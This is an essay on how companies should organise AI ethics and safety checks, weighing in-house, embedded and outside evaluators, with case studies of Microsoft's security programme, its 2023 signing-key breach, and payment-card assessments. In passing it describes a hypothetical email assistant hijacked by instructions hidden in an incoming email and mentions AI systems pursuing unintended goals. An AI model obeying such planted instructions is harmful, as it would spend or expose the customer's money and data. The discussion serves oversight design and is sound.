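# Outside auditors or in-house teams: how companies should organise AI ethics and safety work

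## The two arrangements and what a clean report is worth

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems need people to look for the harm those systems could do. Some employ ethics and safety specialists and seat them with the engineers, as most software companies do with interface designers. Others bring in outside firms or research groups to examine the system, as companies do for part of their computer security. Many do a little of both. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to letting outside testers work inside them with access like an employee's.

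Suppose a company is two months from releasing an AI assistant that reads a customer's email, answers questions about it, and books and pays for things on request. The assistant might work less well for people writing in a second language. It might reveal one customer's messages to another. A fraudster might take control of it with a carefully worded email. The company must decide who will look for these faults before release.

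The company could rely on an embedded team of specialists, employees who work inside the team that builds the assistant. It could rely on a central in-house team, whose members are also employees but work in a separate unit that sets rules for product teams or reviews their work. Or it could pay an outside auditor, a person or firm it does not employ, to check its systems or practices against stated criteria and report a conclusion.

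An evaluator is also an outside body. It tests AI models or assesses their risks, often with no fixed standard to check against, so its work offers less assurance than the word "audit" implies. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, has asked people not to treat its work with developers as meaningful oversight, according to *Assessing AI*, Bogen's (2025) survey of the field for the Center for Democracy & Technology. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes evaluation in its definition of an audit.

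Embedded evaluators are a newer idea. An outside body employs them, but they work inside the company with access close to that of its staff. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to admit such evaluators. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic has since admitted a team from METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

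### Five choices inside one question

Choosing between in-house and outside checkers involves at least five decisions: who employs the checker, who pays, what the checker can see, whether the checker can stop a release, and whether the checker can publish. A company can make each decision separately, so two arrangements with the same name can differ on most of them.

Bogen describes two outside audits of hiring software. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and published the report behind a legal agreement, with no declaration of how far HireVue had influenced the wording of the findings. Pymetrics brought in academics instead. It paid their university through a research grant before it saw any results, and the researchers published the contract, the protocol and the budget. Under the contract, pymetrics could not edit the findings or limit their circulation, except to protect proprietary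 information. Both companies paid for their audits, and other scholars still criticised the pymetrics audit for apparent conflicts of interest, but the pymetrics terms give readers far more reason to trust that a bad result would be published.

How much evaluators can see also doesn't determine how much they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six evaluators who worked inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for four months with limited access but a right to explain those limits in public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's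 chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, addresses these choices almost one by one. It asks that no payment depend on the findings, that evaluators see what highly privileged employees see, that they speak to the board unfiltered, and that redaction be narrow and temporary. It also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. None of its five conditions gives an evaluator the power to hold back a release.

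In-house work divides similarly. Bogen describes the "three lines of defence" common in large companies: the developers manage the risks of what they build, a responsibility or compliance unit gives them rules and tools and oversees them, and an internal audit team checks whether these measures work. An internal auditor has the same employer as the developers but less to gain from a quick launch. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a central in-house team could count as one.

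So independence comes in degrees. It means freedom from financial, career, social or contractual ties that could change what a checker reports. Bogen would judge it by how much the company controls what the checker examines and what becomes public, and by whether the checker hopes for more work afterwards.

### Security and design are mixed already

People who argue about AI ethics teams often mistakenly describe cybersecurity as work that companies outsource and interface design as work that they keep in-house.

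The smallest firms have the strongest reason to hire outside security providers, since they can rarely afford a specialist of their own. Yet the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that only 44% of micro businesses had an external cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. Companies that write their own software often have a standing security group. *Exploring the Shift*, an article on such groups, reports that some are based in a central office and others are spread across the engineering departments. Some firms also have "security champions", developers who take a special interest in security and promote it among their colleagues.

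Firms with these people still hire outsiders. TechBeacon's *BSIMM12 is here* reports that BSIMM, a long-running study of software security programmes, found 87% of firms using external penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Synopsys, which published a later edition of BSIMM, reported that firms with champions scored 25% higher on average than firms without. The score measures how many security activities a firm carries out, so it is weak evidence that champions prevent break-ins. Firms that spend more on security may simply do more of everything, including appointing champions. In security, Microsoft moved the work into its product teams, while the payment card industry relies on outside assessors.

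Interface design is also mixed. Companies put designers in product teams, but they also run central groups that maintain shared design rules, and they hire agencies and outside usability testers. The more important difference from security is that design work serves the product team's own goal, for example by making the email assistant easier to use. A specialist who wants to delay the launch isn't serving that goal, and may gain much less from sitting beside the engineers.

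### Ethics work and safety work

Ethics work deals with fairness, privacy and effects on users. An executive quoted by Computer Weekly gives typical questions for the person in charge of it: whether a decision is fair, whether anyone can explain it, and whether it widens or narrows inequality. Safety work deals with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking into computer networks, and with unintended behaviour, such as a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The two kinds of work overlap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and a fourth category, social effects such as addiction to AI, which an ethics team might equally see as its job.

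The two kinds of work may still need different arrangements. Whether the email assistant treats second-language writers fairly depends on who its customers are, what data the team chose and what happens when the assistant misreads a message. Someone on the team from the first week can influence all of these. Outsiders can also test for unfairness once the product is on sale, without special access. Bogen describes Gender Shades, a study that compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis systems across gender and skin tone. Its researchers say it prompted three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially.

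The assistant's work with email has little bearing on whether its underlying model could help someone attack a power company. A developer trains the model once and builds many products on it, so a few people with rare skills can test it for all of them. To do this properly, they need early access to confidential information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the gravest risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Unfair treatment also tends to produce complaints that give the company a chance to correct it, while a severe safety failure may leave no such chance.

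All this favours embedded staff for much ethics work and specialist evaluators for much safety work. This is only a presumption, because some ethics problems are technical, such as a model leaking private data from its training, and some safety problems are product decisions, such as whether to let an assistant spend money without asking.

### The argument for outside specialists

1. Finding serious faults in AI systems takes expertise that few people have, and a company cannot put such a person in every product team.
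2. Employees have salaries, careers and friendships that depend on the company, so they have reasons to look less hard or to soften what they find.
3. A small in-house team lets the company announce that specialists have reviewed the product, and the public then trusts the product more than the review justifies.
4. Outside specialists can serve many companies, and no single product launch decides their careers.
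5. Therefore companies should have outside specialists check their systems.

It is plausible that expertise is scarce. TechBeacon cites a practitioner who calls access to skilled people the biggest challenge in penetration testing for the past 40 years. But scarcity is a reason to share experts, and a large company can share them among its products through a central in-house team. Scarcity therefore justifies outside auditors only for companies too small to employ a good team.

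Conflict of interest is the main reason to doubt a clean report from an in-house team. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. Bogen adds that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own tests, that they may pick the methods most likely to make them look good, and that their lawyers may resist putting findings in writing. But the company usually pays outside auditors too, and Bogen also points out that an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften a report. This incentive is weaker for some outsiders than for others. In notes on third-party risk assessment written for the forum LessWrong, Buck says that the research group Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with AI developers.

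The premise about small teams concerns false assurance, which is more confidence in a system's safety than the check behind it justifies. It seems right to distrust a two-person ethics team whose name appears in a press release. But an outside firm with two weeks and a login can mislead the public just as badly, and the word "independent" on its report's cover may make it worse.

### The argument for embedding

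1. Early design choices, such as what the system is for, what data it learns from and what it may do without asking, settle most of the harm a product can do.
2. Outsiders usually arrive when the product is nearly finished and changes are expensive.
3. Outsiders do not know the product, its users or the reasons behind its design.
4. Embedded specialists are present when the team makes the early choices, and they know the context.
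5. Therefore companies should put specialists inside their product teams.

Tigard (2025), in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, makes this case from experience of embedded projects and complains that companies too often hire ethicists to review products already built. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an older version of the case in *Should ethicists be inside or outside a profession?* (Yudkowsky, 2018), an essay written in 2007. He was answering Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who had told an interviewer that scientists should not have to worry about the effects of their inventions and that society needs "a separation of powers". Yudkowsky replied that inspection can only confirm that an engineer tried to build something safe, such as an elevator, and cannot replace the work of building it.

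Yudkowsky's argument is stronger than the one companies usually act on, and it fits their practice less well than it first appears. He wants the same person to have both technical and ethical skill, so an ethicist who sits beside the engineers but cannot follow their mathematics would not be enough. He also grants that somebody must keep managers from demanding that the product ship at once without its safety features. An embedded specialist who answers to those managers is badly placed to do that.

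The claim that early choices determine most of the harm is a guess. Kim and colleagues say that problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix when found early, which is reasonable, but they offer this as a rationale for their method and did not measure it. Tigard doesn't give a figure either. It is also uncertain whether in-house specialists change the early choices, even when they are present for them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of people who do this work in companies, calls it a critical first line of defence while outside auditing remains undeveloped, but finds it unclear whether such initiatives produce robust change in organisations.

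Many outside checks do come late and lack context, but a contract can fix both problems. Apollo Research makes the same complaint about tests run on a final model shortly before release, and concludes that outsiders should come in earlier and see more. Apollo had already taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is fair. If outsiders can arrive in the first month and attend the meetings, lateness is no reason to prefer employees.

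An in-house team's lack of independence is harder to fix. Tigard recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you – we just want to help." A promise like that probably gets a specialist into more meetings, but it also weakens their standing to object when a meeting goes wrong.

### What a clean report is worth

The two arguments are largely about different stages of a check, finding a fault and reporting it. The detection rate is the chance that a checker finds a serious fault if there is one. The reporting rate is the chance that a fault, once found, is reported unsoftened to people who can act on it. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the check exposes the fault. Access and context mainly raise the detection rate, and independence mainly raises the reporting rate.

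The following figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates for AI companies. Suppose the email assistant has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault, and suppose no checker ever raises a false alarm. A strong embedded team finds 80% of serious faults but, because its members answer to the managers who want to launch, reports only 40% of those it finds. It therefore exposes 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of faults. The report comes back clean. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a fault is there anyway:

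(0.2 × 0.68) ÷ (0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.136 ÷ 0.936 = 14.5%

Suppose 200 of 1,000 such products have a serious fault, and the team exposes 64 of them. The other 136 receive a clean report, as do the 800 sound products, so 136 of the 936 clean reports are for faulty products.

| Who checks | Detection rate | Reporting rate | Chance of exposing a fault | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
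| Tiny in-house team | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 18.7% |
| Strong embedded team | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 14.5% |
| Outsider with little access | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 14.5% |
| Embedded evaluator | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 11.3% |
| Strong embedded team and outsider, with independent misses | – | – | 0.54 | 10.4% |

The tiny team's clean report lowers the risk only from 20% to 18.7%, so a company that advertises the review as a pass is giving false assurance. Clean reports from the strong team and the poorly informed outsider leave the same risk because only the product of the detection and reporting rates matters. For the same reason, raising the lower of the two rates helps more. Raising the strong team's reporting rate from 0.4 to 0.5 brings the risk down to 13.0%. To get the same improvement from detection alone, the team would have to find every fault.

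The table is unfair to embedded teams because it starts every arrangement from the same 20% risk of a fault, while the best argument for embedding is that good advice in the first month prevents faults. If early advice halved the initial risk to 10%, a clean report from the same team would leave a 7.0% chance of a fault, lower than for any arrangement in the table. A clean report cannot show whether embedded teams actually reduce the initial risk by anything like that much.

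Real reports do not state a detection rate, so readers have to judge it from other things, such as scope, meaning the systems, risks and dates that the check covers. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI says the most useful reports specify which claim the test was meant to check. A clean result on fraud, for instance, does not show that the risk of a privacy leak is low. Dates matter because companies keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much an auditor verified directly and how much they took on the company's word. They say the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

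The 10.4% for two checks together assumes that a fault which escapes the team is no more likely than any other to escape the outsider. The team and the outsider each fail to expose 68% of faults, so if their misses are independent, both fail on 0.68 × 0.68 = 46%. There are good reasons to doubt that independence. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team censor their own doubts, and see outsiders as the remedy. But outsiders may have trained in the same places and use the same tests, and they may also be reading the company's own evidence. Buck separates generating facts, as a penetration tester does, from analysing evidence, and expects that third parties should generate only a small part of the facts that matter. An analyst who works from the company's test results will also miss whatever those tests missed.

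The company itself can also create a shared blind spot. Suppose half of all serious faults lie in a part of the assistant that managers would rather not discuss. The embedded team finds faults there and keeps quiet, and the outsider never gets access. Each exposes 64% of the faults in the other half. Their overall rates still match the table, but together they now miss 56% of faults, so two clean reports leave a 12.4% chance of a fault instead of 10.4%. If the outsider exposes only faults that the team has already exposed, the second report adds nothing and the chance stays at 14.5%.

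## Microsoft's move of security work into its product teams

In 2002 Microsoft began making its product engineers responsible for security. It kept a central team to check their work and sometimes hired outsiders. It now has more than twenty years of results, including one very public failure, so its history is a good test of how much a company can do with its own staff.

### From a memo to a compulsory process

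In 2001 a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, hit Microsoft's customers. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* lists Code Red and Nimda among the attacks that led to a change of policy. That December Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, spent two hours explaining software flaws to Bill Gates, its co-founder and chairman, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates had read it by the following Monday.

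On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all full-time employees a memo on "trustworthy computing", telling them to choose security whenever it competed with new features. The Register, a technology news site, printed the memo in full and suspected a "PR smokescreen". But Microsoft did stop work, and USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the New York Times, describes the plan for 7,000 programmers to halt development for February 2002 and take security training.

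Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, call these efforts "security pushes". Whole teams took the training and then searched their own code for flaws. Windows Server 2003 was already in its testing stage, so its engineers had to cram work that belonged in every stage of development into a short period. The pushes disrupted schedules across the company, and Lipner and Howard think the work would have been much harder without active support from senior management.

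Microsoft then spread the same work over the whole life of a product and called this the Security Development Lifecycle. From 2004 it made the lifecycle compulsory for software that handles sensitive information, that organisations use, or that connects to a network. Stand-alone games for small children were exempt. In 2005 Howard told eWEEK that the rule covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped.

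### Who did which step

At Microsoft, the engineers who built each product did most of the security work themselves, rather than having a security specialist in every product team, as companies do with interface designers. A central in-house team, the Secure Windows Initiative, wrote the rules, taught the courses, assigned each product an adviser and reviewed the result. Microsoft kept this team small so that responsibility would stay with the product teams. Yudkowsky wanted the same person to be able to build a system and make it safe, and Microsoft's arrangement is close to that, although a typical training course lasted only half a day.

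Engineers had to renew their training every year. Howard, in *How Do They Do It?*, complains that universities taught how security features such as firewalls work, but not how to write ordinary features that resist attack. When a product team started planning a new version, it asked the central team for an adviser, called a "security buddy". The adviser stayed with the team until release and warned its managers if the security work fell behind.

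During design, the product engineers drew up a threat model. For each component, they listed what was worth protecting, how someone could reach it, what harm an attacker could do and how likely that was. Then they chose a defence. For the email assistant, the customer's bank card is worth protecting, and a fraudster could try to reach it by hiding instructions in an incoming email. The team might decide that the assistant must ask the customer before it pays anyone.

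The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the lifecycle. Lipner and Howard add that bug counts understate its value because threat modelling prevents some flaws from being introduced. This somewhat supports the claim that early choices determine most of the harm, but it is the opinion of the people who ran the process.

The coding rules were more mechanical. Microsoft banned a list of common functions in the C programming language from new code, and engineers had to remove them from old code over time. One banned function, strcpy, copies text without checking that it fits the space available, and an attacker can sometimes use the overflow to take control of the program. Engineers also ran tools that scan code for known kinds of mistake, and had to fix the security problems these tools flagged.

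The team tested the product by "fuzzing" it, which means feeding it deliberately corrupted files or messages to see whether it fails. Late in development, the whole team held another security push. Every file of code had a named person responsible for it, and the push could not end until someone had reviewed the most exposed code.

The central team controlled the last step before release, the Final Security Review, which took place two to six months before the software was complete. The product team filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. The reviewers then rechecked bugs that the product team had dismissed as irrelevant to security, a sensible precaution because a team with a deadline has a reason to play down serious faults. They also checked whether the product could withstand flaws recently found in similar software, and for a major release they tried to break into it.

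It is less clear whether the central team could hold a release. Lipner and Howard say that software covered by the lifecycle could not ship without the review, but that the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and gave the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack. Howard writes that the findings led to a decision to release the software or rework parts of it, but does not say who decided. The review was therefore compulsory, but its findings seem to have been advisory. They could still carry weight when they reached top management, and Lipner and Howard credit the review with significant changes to the default settings of Windows Server 2003.

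After release, dedicated staff traced reported flaws to their causes and asked which test or tool would have caught them. Microsoft used the answers to revise the lifecycle twice a year.

### The fall in reported flaws

Lipner and Howard measured the results by counting security bulletins, in which Microsoft announces flaws and their fixes. They compared the first year of Windows 2000, built without the lifecycle, with the first year of Windows Server 2003, built using most of it. For the database program SQL Server, they compared the 24 months before and after an update that had gone through a security push, and for the email program Exchange they did the same over 18 months. They report significant improvements in all three products. The web server in Windows Server 2003 needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. Howard put the overall reduction in security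 defects at about 50 to 60%.

Lipner and Howard called it premature to make conclusive claims, because the samples were small and the periods short. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons also each follow one product as it ages, and outsiders may have found the easiest flaws before the update came out. The count could then have fallen without any security push.

A bulletin count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. Suppose two versions of a program each contain 100 serious flaws. Outsiders find 40 in the older version and 20 in the newer one, because fewer of them are searching it. The count halves, even though the newer version is no safer. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), an essay from the week after Gates's memo, warned that progress in trustworthiness would be harder to measure than progress in performance or features.

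Microsoft had a better test, though Lipner and Howard give no figures for it. Microsoft took flaws that outsiders had reported in older versions and checked whether the same attacks worked on versions still in development. In a growing number of cases they did not. Trying the same attack on both versions avoids much of the problem of changing effort, but it can't reveal flaws that exist only in the newer one. Overall, the lifecycle probably did reduce the number of serious flaws, but by how much is very uncertain.

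Recent totals cannot settle the question, because AI has changed how companies search for flaws. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, network and access settings together to find weaknesses that an attacker could combine. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of its findings. The company also reports fixing over 550,000 critical and high-risk flaws in open-source software. If such tools found 80 of the 100 flaws in the newer program above, the count would be four times as high as before, with no change in the code. A high total for 2026 may therefore reflect better searching, so it can't be fairly compared with the totals from 2003.

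### Outside testers and security champions

Lipner and Howard considered handing the central team's role to a contractor but preferred to keep it in-house. They argued that security staff had to be available throughout design and development, and that the company had to trust them with sensitive technical and business information. Consultants might help build and train the team.

Outsiders had a smaller part at the end. A major product's final review included a penetration test, and Microsoft could hire an outside firm to help. But Lipner and Howard insist that penetration testing "is not the way to achieve security". Microsoft used it to judge whether the product was ready. If the testers found many flaws, earlier steps had gone wrong, and the team had to revisit those steps as well as fix the flaws. Their point is a good argument against relying on a late outside test to make a product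 safe, but a much weaker one against using the test to find out whether the in-house work has succeeded.

Other outsiders look for flaws without a contract. Microsoft had long worked with people who reported flaws, but it launched its first bug bounties, which pay for such reports, only in 2013. Bounties create a different incentive from audits because bounty hunters are paid only if they find something. The company still decides which products qualify and which reports deserve money, and most bounty hunters see little more of a product than ordinary customers do. A month without reports is also poor evidence of safety, since nobody has agreed to look for flaws.

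Howard recommends naming "point people for security" within the product teams to keep up with new attacks, press developers to follow secure practices and speak up when a decision is hard. Companies now often call such engineers security champions. Unlike Microsoft's security buddies, who belonged to the central team, champions usually work for the manager who wants to ship the product.

There is little good evidence on whether security champions make software safer, because the BSIMM comparison of firms with and without them counted only security activities. A more convincing study would give champions to half of a group of similar teams in one company, then have the same testers look for flaws in all the teams' software.

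### The stolen key

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email on Microsoft's cloud service. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The most detailed account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government body of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

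When a customer signs in, the service issues a token, a digital pass that gives access to the mailbox. Microsoft marks each token with a secret signing key, and anyone who has the key can forge tokens. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016. It was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the email service checked tokens meant that the key also worked for company and government accounts.

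Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated this for business customers, but staff still replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand. In 2021, after this manual work contributed to a major outage, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys at all. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March. Microsoft had no alarm to alert the responsible teams that the key was still in use.

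The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the break-in using a rule it had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes. It could do this only because it paid extra for a licence with more detailed logs. Its security staff noticed the activity on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the thieves had obtained the key but still did not know the answer when the Board finished its review nine months later.

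Microsoft also left the public with a wrong explanation. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably escaped in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the Board in November. But it did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed the explanation would think Microsoft knew how the thieves had got in.

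The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It quoted Gates's 2002 memo and found that the company had drifted from it.

The lifecycle covers some of these errors better than others. A threat model should have caught the flaw in the token check, which arose when Microsoft published the keys for consumer and business accounts in one place without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. The lifecycle was less suited to catching the ageing key, because the 2005 version centred on the release of new software and the consumer sign-in system was more than twenty years old. A review before release is badly timed to catch a decision about running a service, such as the decision to stop replacing keys.

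### Deputy security chiefs and pay

Microsoft had announced a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later repeated Gates's instruction in a memo quoted by Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog. He wrote that anyone faced with a choice between security and another priority should "Do security." According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push*, the company devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme.

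The most relevant change for other companies is a new management role, the deputy chief information security officer. Microsoft appointed 13 of these deputies in 2024, some in engineering divisions and others in central security functions, TechRepublic reported. They report directly to the company's chief information security officer, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. A deputy in an engineering division can therefore learn the product at first hand without depending on the head of that product for a good appraisal. That should raise the reporting rate without lowering the detection rate much, though the deputy still has the same employer. By November 2025 Microsoft had added three more deputy functions, covering suppliers, business departments such as marketing and finance, and European cybersecurity law.

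Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review, as Computer Weekly reported, and tied a small part of its leaders' pay to it. In its October 2025 statement to shareholders, Microsoft says that security determined 10% of Nadella's annual cash bonus for the year to June 2025. Shares made up 83% of his total target pay, and the rest was his salary and a target bonus of three times his salary. The bonus was therefore about 12.75% of his target pay, and the part tied to security was roughly 1.3%.

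The directors gave him 140% of the target amount for security, out of a possible 200%. His share award was based entirely on measures of revenue growth, with an adjustment for shareholder returns. A serious breach could still cost him more than 1.3% by driving customers away or lowering the share price, but those pressures existed before 2023 and did not prevent the intrusion.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface* reports that Hayete Gallot has replaced Charlie Bell as head of security, and that Bell now oversees engineering quality. Gallot runs both the existing security leadership team and the security products that Microsoft sells, and these roles can conflict. For example, the State Department detected the intrusion with logs that Microsoft sold as an extra, and the Board told cloud companies to stop charging for such logs.

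Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. The company says that phishing-resistant sign-in methods now protect 99.97% of its user-device pairs. In September, Geller's *Accountability, oversight and AI* (2026) reported that company leaders were seeing results. These are useful signs of effort, but they come from Microsoft, and most measure the defences it has installed. They don't show how often attackers still get through.

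### Did embedding fail?

Keeping security work inside the company does not fully explain the intrusion, because in-house teams can do much better. The Board found that other large cloud providers had defences Microsoft lacked. After Chinese hackers attacked it in 2009, Google rebuilt its sign-in system so that, where possible, it keeps a record of every token it issues and can reject a forged one. It also automated the replacement of keys wherever it could. Google's own engineers run that system. However, the Board compared the providers' technical defences, not how they organised their security staff, so its findings cannot show whether Google's engineers had a stronger central team behind them or just better priorities.

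Microsoft did have some outside checks. Large cloud companies routinely pay for audits to win certifications, and those that serve US government agencies go through a federal authorisation programme that uses outside assessors. But outside assessors will not find an old signing key if the age of keys is not part of their scope. The Board recommended updating the federal programme and adding special reviews after serious incidents.

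The ageing key is evidence that Microsoft needed a check on its product teams, but a central team inside the company would have been enough if it had a list of active keys and the authority to insist on replacing them. The false explanation is stronger evidence that Microsoft needed an outside check. Microsoft had found the error in its statement by November 2023, but corrected it only after the Board, an outside body, had kept asking. The Board could also publish its criticism, which an employee could hardly have done.

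So the case is mainly evidence against embedding security work in product teams without an outside check. It is only one case, and people know about it because it went badly. In-house teams at many other companies may have prevented similar failures without the public hearing about it.

The Board also proposed a permanent outside check. Each year the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would assess each major cloud provider against a list of practices, including automatic key replacement, and publish the results. It would also publish any refusals to answer. This would need far less access than a full audit, and companies would find it hard to answer vaguely.

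Microsoft has drawn a different lesson, that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". Continuous checks are better for anything that changes daily, but the 2016 key stayed in use for more than two years after its planned retirement, so even auditors who came once a year would have had two chances to find it.

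## Outside security assessors in the payment card industry

Companies that handle card payments already face the kind of yearly check that might have caught Microsoft's old signing key. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require them to follow a common security standard and show every year that they do. Accredited firms make a business of checking them. The arrangement has run for about two decades and has produced some famous failures and useful statistics.

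### What the card networks require

At first Visa ran its own security programme. In 2006 five networks (Visa, Mastercard, Discover, American Express and JCB) founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain a shared set of rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains that shops and payment processors, which carry payment details between shops and the networks, must meet the standard to take part in the card systems. Exclusion is a strong sanction, since few shops could survive on cash alone.

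The standard has twelve main requirements. Companies must, for example, encrypt card numbers sent over public networks, keep records of who accesses card data, and test their defences regularly. Each requirement breaks down into detailed items that an assessor can mark as in place or missing.

The rules cover only the systems that store, process or transmit card data, and the systems connected to them. A company can therefore make its assessment cheaper by separating those systems from the rest of its network. This is also sensible engineering, because someone who breaks into the marketing department's website should not be able to reach card data. But the approach depends on the separation being secure, and the assessor has less reason to look closely at the rest of the network.

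The council accredits outside auditors, called Qualified Security Assessors. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021), they need experience in both security and auditing, professional certificates, yearly training with an exam, and insurance. An assessor may not examine a company that it controls or has invested in, and may not accept gifts. But it may examine a client that uses the assessor's security products if it discloses this in the report. If it recommends one of its products as a remedy, it must also mention competing ones.

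These rules cover ownership and bribery but not the most common conflict of interest, which is that the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor and can replace it the next year. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how that freedom affects audit reports.

The assessor's work ends in a Report on Compliance and a short form summarising it, the Attestation of Compliance. BSI, a standards and certification company, says firms normally also need a quarterly scan of their internet-facing systems. According to the trade magazine Digital Transactions, Verizon, which sells these assessments, wrote in 2015 that the yearly report proves only that a company "was able to demonstrate compliance at that moment", and only for the sample of sites and devices the assessor checked.

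Most merchants are never examined by an outside assessor. According to Mastercard's *Site data protection merchant levels*, a merchant needs the full yearly assessment if it handles more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year. Merchants with one to six million fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Mastercard does not require smaller merchants to prove their compliance to it, and leaves their banks to manage the risk.

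Even the largest merchants can often assess their security in-house. Mastercard accepts a report signed by an outside assessor, an employee whom the council has certified as an internal assessor, or, unless a law forbids it, one of the merchant's executives. Visa also accepts an internal report if a company officer signs it. The card industry therefore relies on outsiders less than its reputation suggests, although the networks do insist on a written standard and a signed report.

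### Heartland's old web form

Heartland Payment Systems was the fifth-largest payment processor in the United States, handling more than four billion transactions a year for over 250,000 businesses. In late 2007 hackers found a flaw in a web form whose code dated from about 2001. The flaw allowed "SQL injection", in which a visitor types database commands into a box meant for ordinary text, such as a name, and the database runs them.

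The form led to Heartland's corporate network, which was separate from its payment network. The hackers spent almost six months getting from one to the other while evading several antivirus programs. They then installed "sniffer" software, which copied card numbers and expiry dates as they passed through. Heartland received a warning of a possible intrusion in October 2008 and confirmed the breach on 16 January 2009, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Heartland's Robert Carr*. It told the public four days later. *Lawsuit*, a DataBreaches.net post by Dissent (2009), gives a later estimate of 130 million card accounts, which made the breach the largest known hack at the time.

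Assessors had certified Heartland as compliant several times while the flaw was there. SC Media's *Change of heart* names the assessor as Trustwave, a large Chicago firm, and quotes Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, complaining that the audit was dated 30 April and the theft came "a couple of weeks later". If this account and Cheney's dates are right, the hackers had already been inside the corporate network for months when Trustwave finished the audit.

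Scope is probably part of the reason nobody noticed the flaw. Carr later advised other companies to give auditors a wide scope, because the thieves had reached the payment network through a different network. Cheney doesn't say whether Trustwave had formally excluded the web form or had examined it and missed the flaw. But Heartland also missed the flaw in its own annual audits and continuous monitoring, so it would be unfair to blame only the outsiders. The team that Heartland had to hire after the breach knew there had been a break-in and still needed six weeks to find the cause.

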